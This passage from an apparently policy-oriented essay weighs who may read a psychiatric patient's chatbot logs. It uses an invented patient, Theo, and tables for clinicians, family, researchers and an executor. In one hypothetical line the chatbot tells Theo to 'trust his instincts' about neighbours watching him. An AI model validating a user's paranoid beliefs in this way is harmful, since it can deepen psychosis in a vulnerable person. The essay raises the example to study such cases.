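A summary is therefore best used as an index. Each statement should link to the messages behind it, and the clinician should read those messages before acting. She should also sample some nights that the summary doesn't mention. Summaries protect privacy less than they seem to, because a line such as "worried that his family will find out he is gay" can reveal as much as the conversation it came from.

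### Access records, notice and deletion

An access record lists who opened a log, when, which parts and for what reason. It discourages staff from opening logs out of curiosity and lets the user find out later what happened. It fails if nobody checks it, and it can't capture someone photographing the screen or a husband reading his wife's unlocked phone. Companies could also make it technically harder to open a log without leaving a trace. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype that encrypts whole conversations and is meant to hold people accountable for what they disclose, though its developers have demonstrated it only on invented data.

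Notifying the user gives them a chance to object, explain or correct a misreading. But they may be too ill to take in the notice, or a controlling partner may read the email first. The notice may also prompt the user to delete everything, which is one reason to preserve the log first. If a relative raised the concern, the notice shouldn't identify them without their agreement.

Deleting a log after use prevents it from being kept longer than needed, but only if no copies remain in email, backups or a patient's chart. Under EU law, a company can't require vetted researchers to delete data unless the regulator's request includes that condition, so the regulator should write a deletion date into every request for chat logs. The record of who accessed the log should be kept longer than the log itself, since the user may want to complain a year later.

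### An invented case

Theo is an invented patient. He is 24, lives with his mother in Ohio and works at a garden center. On May 3 he enters a psychiatric ward with a first episode of psychosis, after eight months of daily conversations on an ordinary ChatGPT account. At 30 messages a day, he would have written about 7,200. On his first day in the ward he is too unwell to decide who may read them, but he hasn't objected to anyone reading them.

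Three people ask for the log. In a second version of the example, Theo dies in June, and his aunt, whom he named as executor in a short will, also asks for it.

| Who asks, and why | What they get | Who decides | What Theo is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| His psychiatrist, to learn when he stopped sleeping and whether he took anything | Message times first, then a few nights of chats, read with him | Theo, once he can; if an unknown drug makes it urgent, the psychiatrist and a second doctor | Which nights they read and why, beforehand if possible |
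| His mother, to understand what happened and keep him safe at home | An alert: a short spoken warning about risks, with no log and no summary | Theo; until he can decide, the psychiatrist, who shares only what his mother needs for his care | What the staff told her |
| A university team studying chatbots and psychosis | Nothing now; later, perhaps, the log without names, in a secure data room | Theo, asked after he recovers and again a month later, and an ethics committee | That people might still recognize him, and when he can no longer withdraw |
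| His aunt, to find out why he died | The last two months, and earlier passages about death, self-harm or medication | An independent reader agreed with the company, or a court | Nothing, so the reader looks for any wishes he left |

The first step in all four rows is to preserve the log, and Theo's mother can ask OpenAI to do so on the first evening.

The psychiatrist could use hospital software to summarize the log, if the hospital has a suitable contract. Suppose that, according to the summary, the neighbors began watching Theo in February. In the original messages, Theo might first have asked whether the neighbors were watching him, and ChatGPT might have told him to trust his instincts. She needs to see those messages, but not the 40 conversations about his former girlfriend that the software also processed.

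Theo's mother has a strong claim because she will be looking after him, but the spoken warning satisfies it. Theo can show her a conversation later if he wants to.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the story as it was.

| Changed fact | Psychiatrist | Mother | Research team | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theo refuses | Doesn't read, unless he lacks capacity and a second doctor finds a serious danger | Gets nothing from the log, barring a serious and imminent threat | Gets nothing | Gets only what a court finds necessary |
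| Theo is 15 | Reads with him, with a parent's consent where the law requires it | Gets an alert, and a transcript only if an outsider finds it necessary | Needs his agreement and a parent's permission | Usually a parent, who starts with a stronger claim |
| Theo has deleted the chats | Has the remains preserved and asks him before reading | Gets the same warning, based on what staff know from him | Gets nothing, since nobody should recover deleted chats for research | Writes to the company at once and probably needs a court order |
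| Theo wrote that his mother was harming him | Asks him about it alone | Gets nothing from the log | Waits until he is safe, then asks him | Gets the same passages, but nobody passes them to his mother |

#### Theo refuses

If Theo can make the decision himself, his psychiatrist must accept his refusal. The case is harder if he refuses because he believes the ward staff secretly run ChatGPT. One reasonable rule would respect any refusal unless someone is in danger. Another, closer to English law, would let doctors weigh his wishes against the benefit to his treatment, and might allow them to read six nights of chats if that would change his medication.

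The first rule is better in most cases, because doctors can usually begin treatment without a log and ask Theo again within days. The second rule makes more sense if he is still too ill to decide after weeks and his treatment isn't working.

His refusal doesn't automatically apply to his aunt after he dies, because he may have objected only to his doctors, or only because he was ill. A court should treat the refusal as evidence of what he wanted and start with the narrowest set of passages.

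#### Theo is 15

Two sensible principles conflict here. A parent normally consents to a child's hospital treatment, so a rule that links the log to the treatment would let the teenager's mother read it. A rule based on his privacy would send her an alert but not let her read the transcript. In the UK, the privacy rule would probably prevail.

The clinic can accidentally give her access to the log if the psychiatrist saves the export to Theo's chart, where she may be able to request it as his representative. An outsider might deliberately give her part of the transcript if, for example, an adult has been arranging to meet Theo.

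#### Theo has deleted the chats

Suppose he deleted everything on April 20. OpenAI may finish removing it by May 20, so a letter sent in the first week of his stay could still save it. The meaning of the deletion depends on when and why he did it. If he cleared his history every month while he was well, he probably wanted it gone. If he did it at 4 a.m. because he thought the police were reading his conversations, the deletion may have been part of the illness.

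Suspending deletion whenever a user enters hospital would protect Theo, but people hiding from violent partners are safer if the company deletes their chats as soon as they ask. A fair compromise in his case is for the company to keep the chats unread until he is well enough to say whether he still wants them deleted.

#### Theo named his mother as a source of harm

In January, Theo told ChatGPT that his mother was putting something in his food. This may be a delusion, since many people with psychosis fear those closest to them, or it may be true. A reader can't tell which from the log or from a summary, and a summary might present the poisoning as a fact or dismiss it as a symptom.

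A rule that withholds the log from anyone the user has accused does little harm if the accusation is false, because his mother can still help him without reading his chats. If the rule also barred her from visiting, a delusion could cut him off from his main supporter. Staff should therefore decide about the log at once, but decide about visits only after they have spoken to him alone and checked what they can. If he were 15, they might also have to report the accusation to child protection authorities.

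Nobody knows about the accusation until somebody has read the log or asked Theo, so his mother shouldn't be the first reader. Before staff tell her anything, they should ask him privately who must not hear about his chats. If they withhold the chats from her, they shouldn't tell her why, since the reason would reveal the accusation.

If Theo, like most 24-year-olds, had no will, a court might well put his mother in charge of his estate, and she could then ask OpenAI for the chats in which he accused her. His aunt or the hospital could ask the court to appoint someone else. If the hospital has a copy of the chats, HIPAA lets it refuse to treat his mother as his representative when it reasonably believes she may have abused him.
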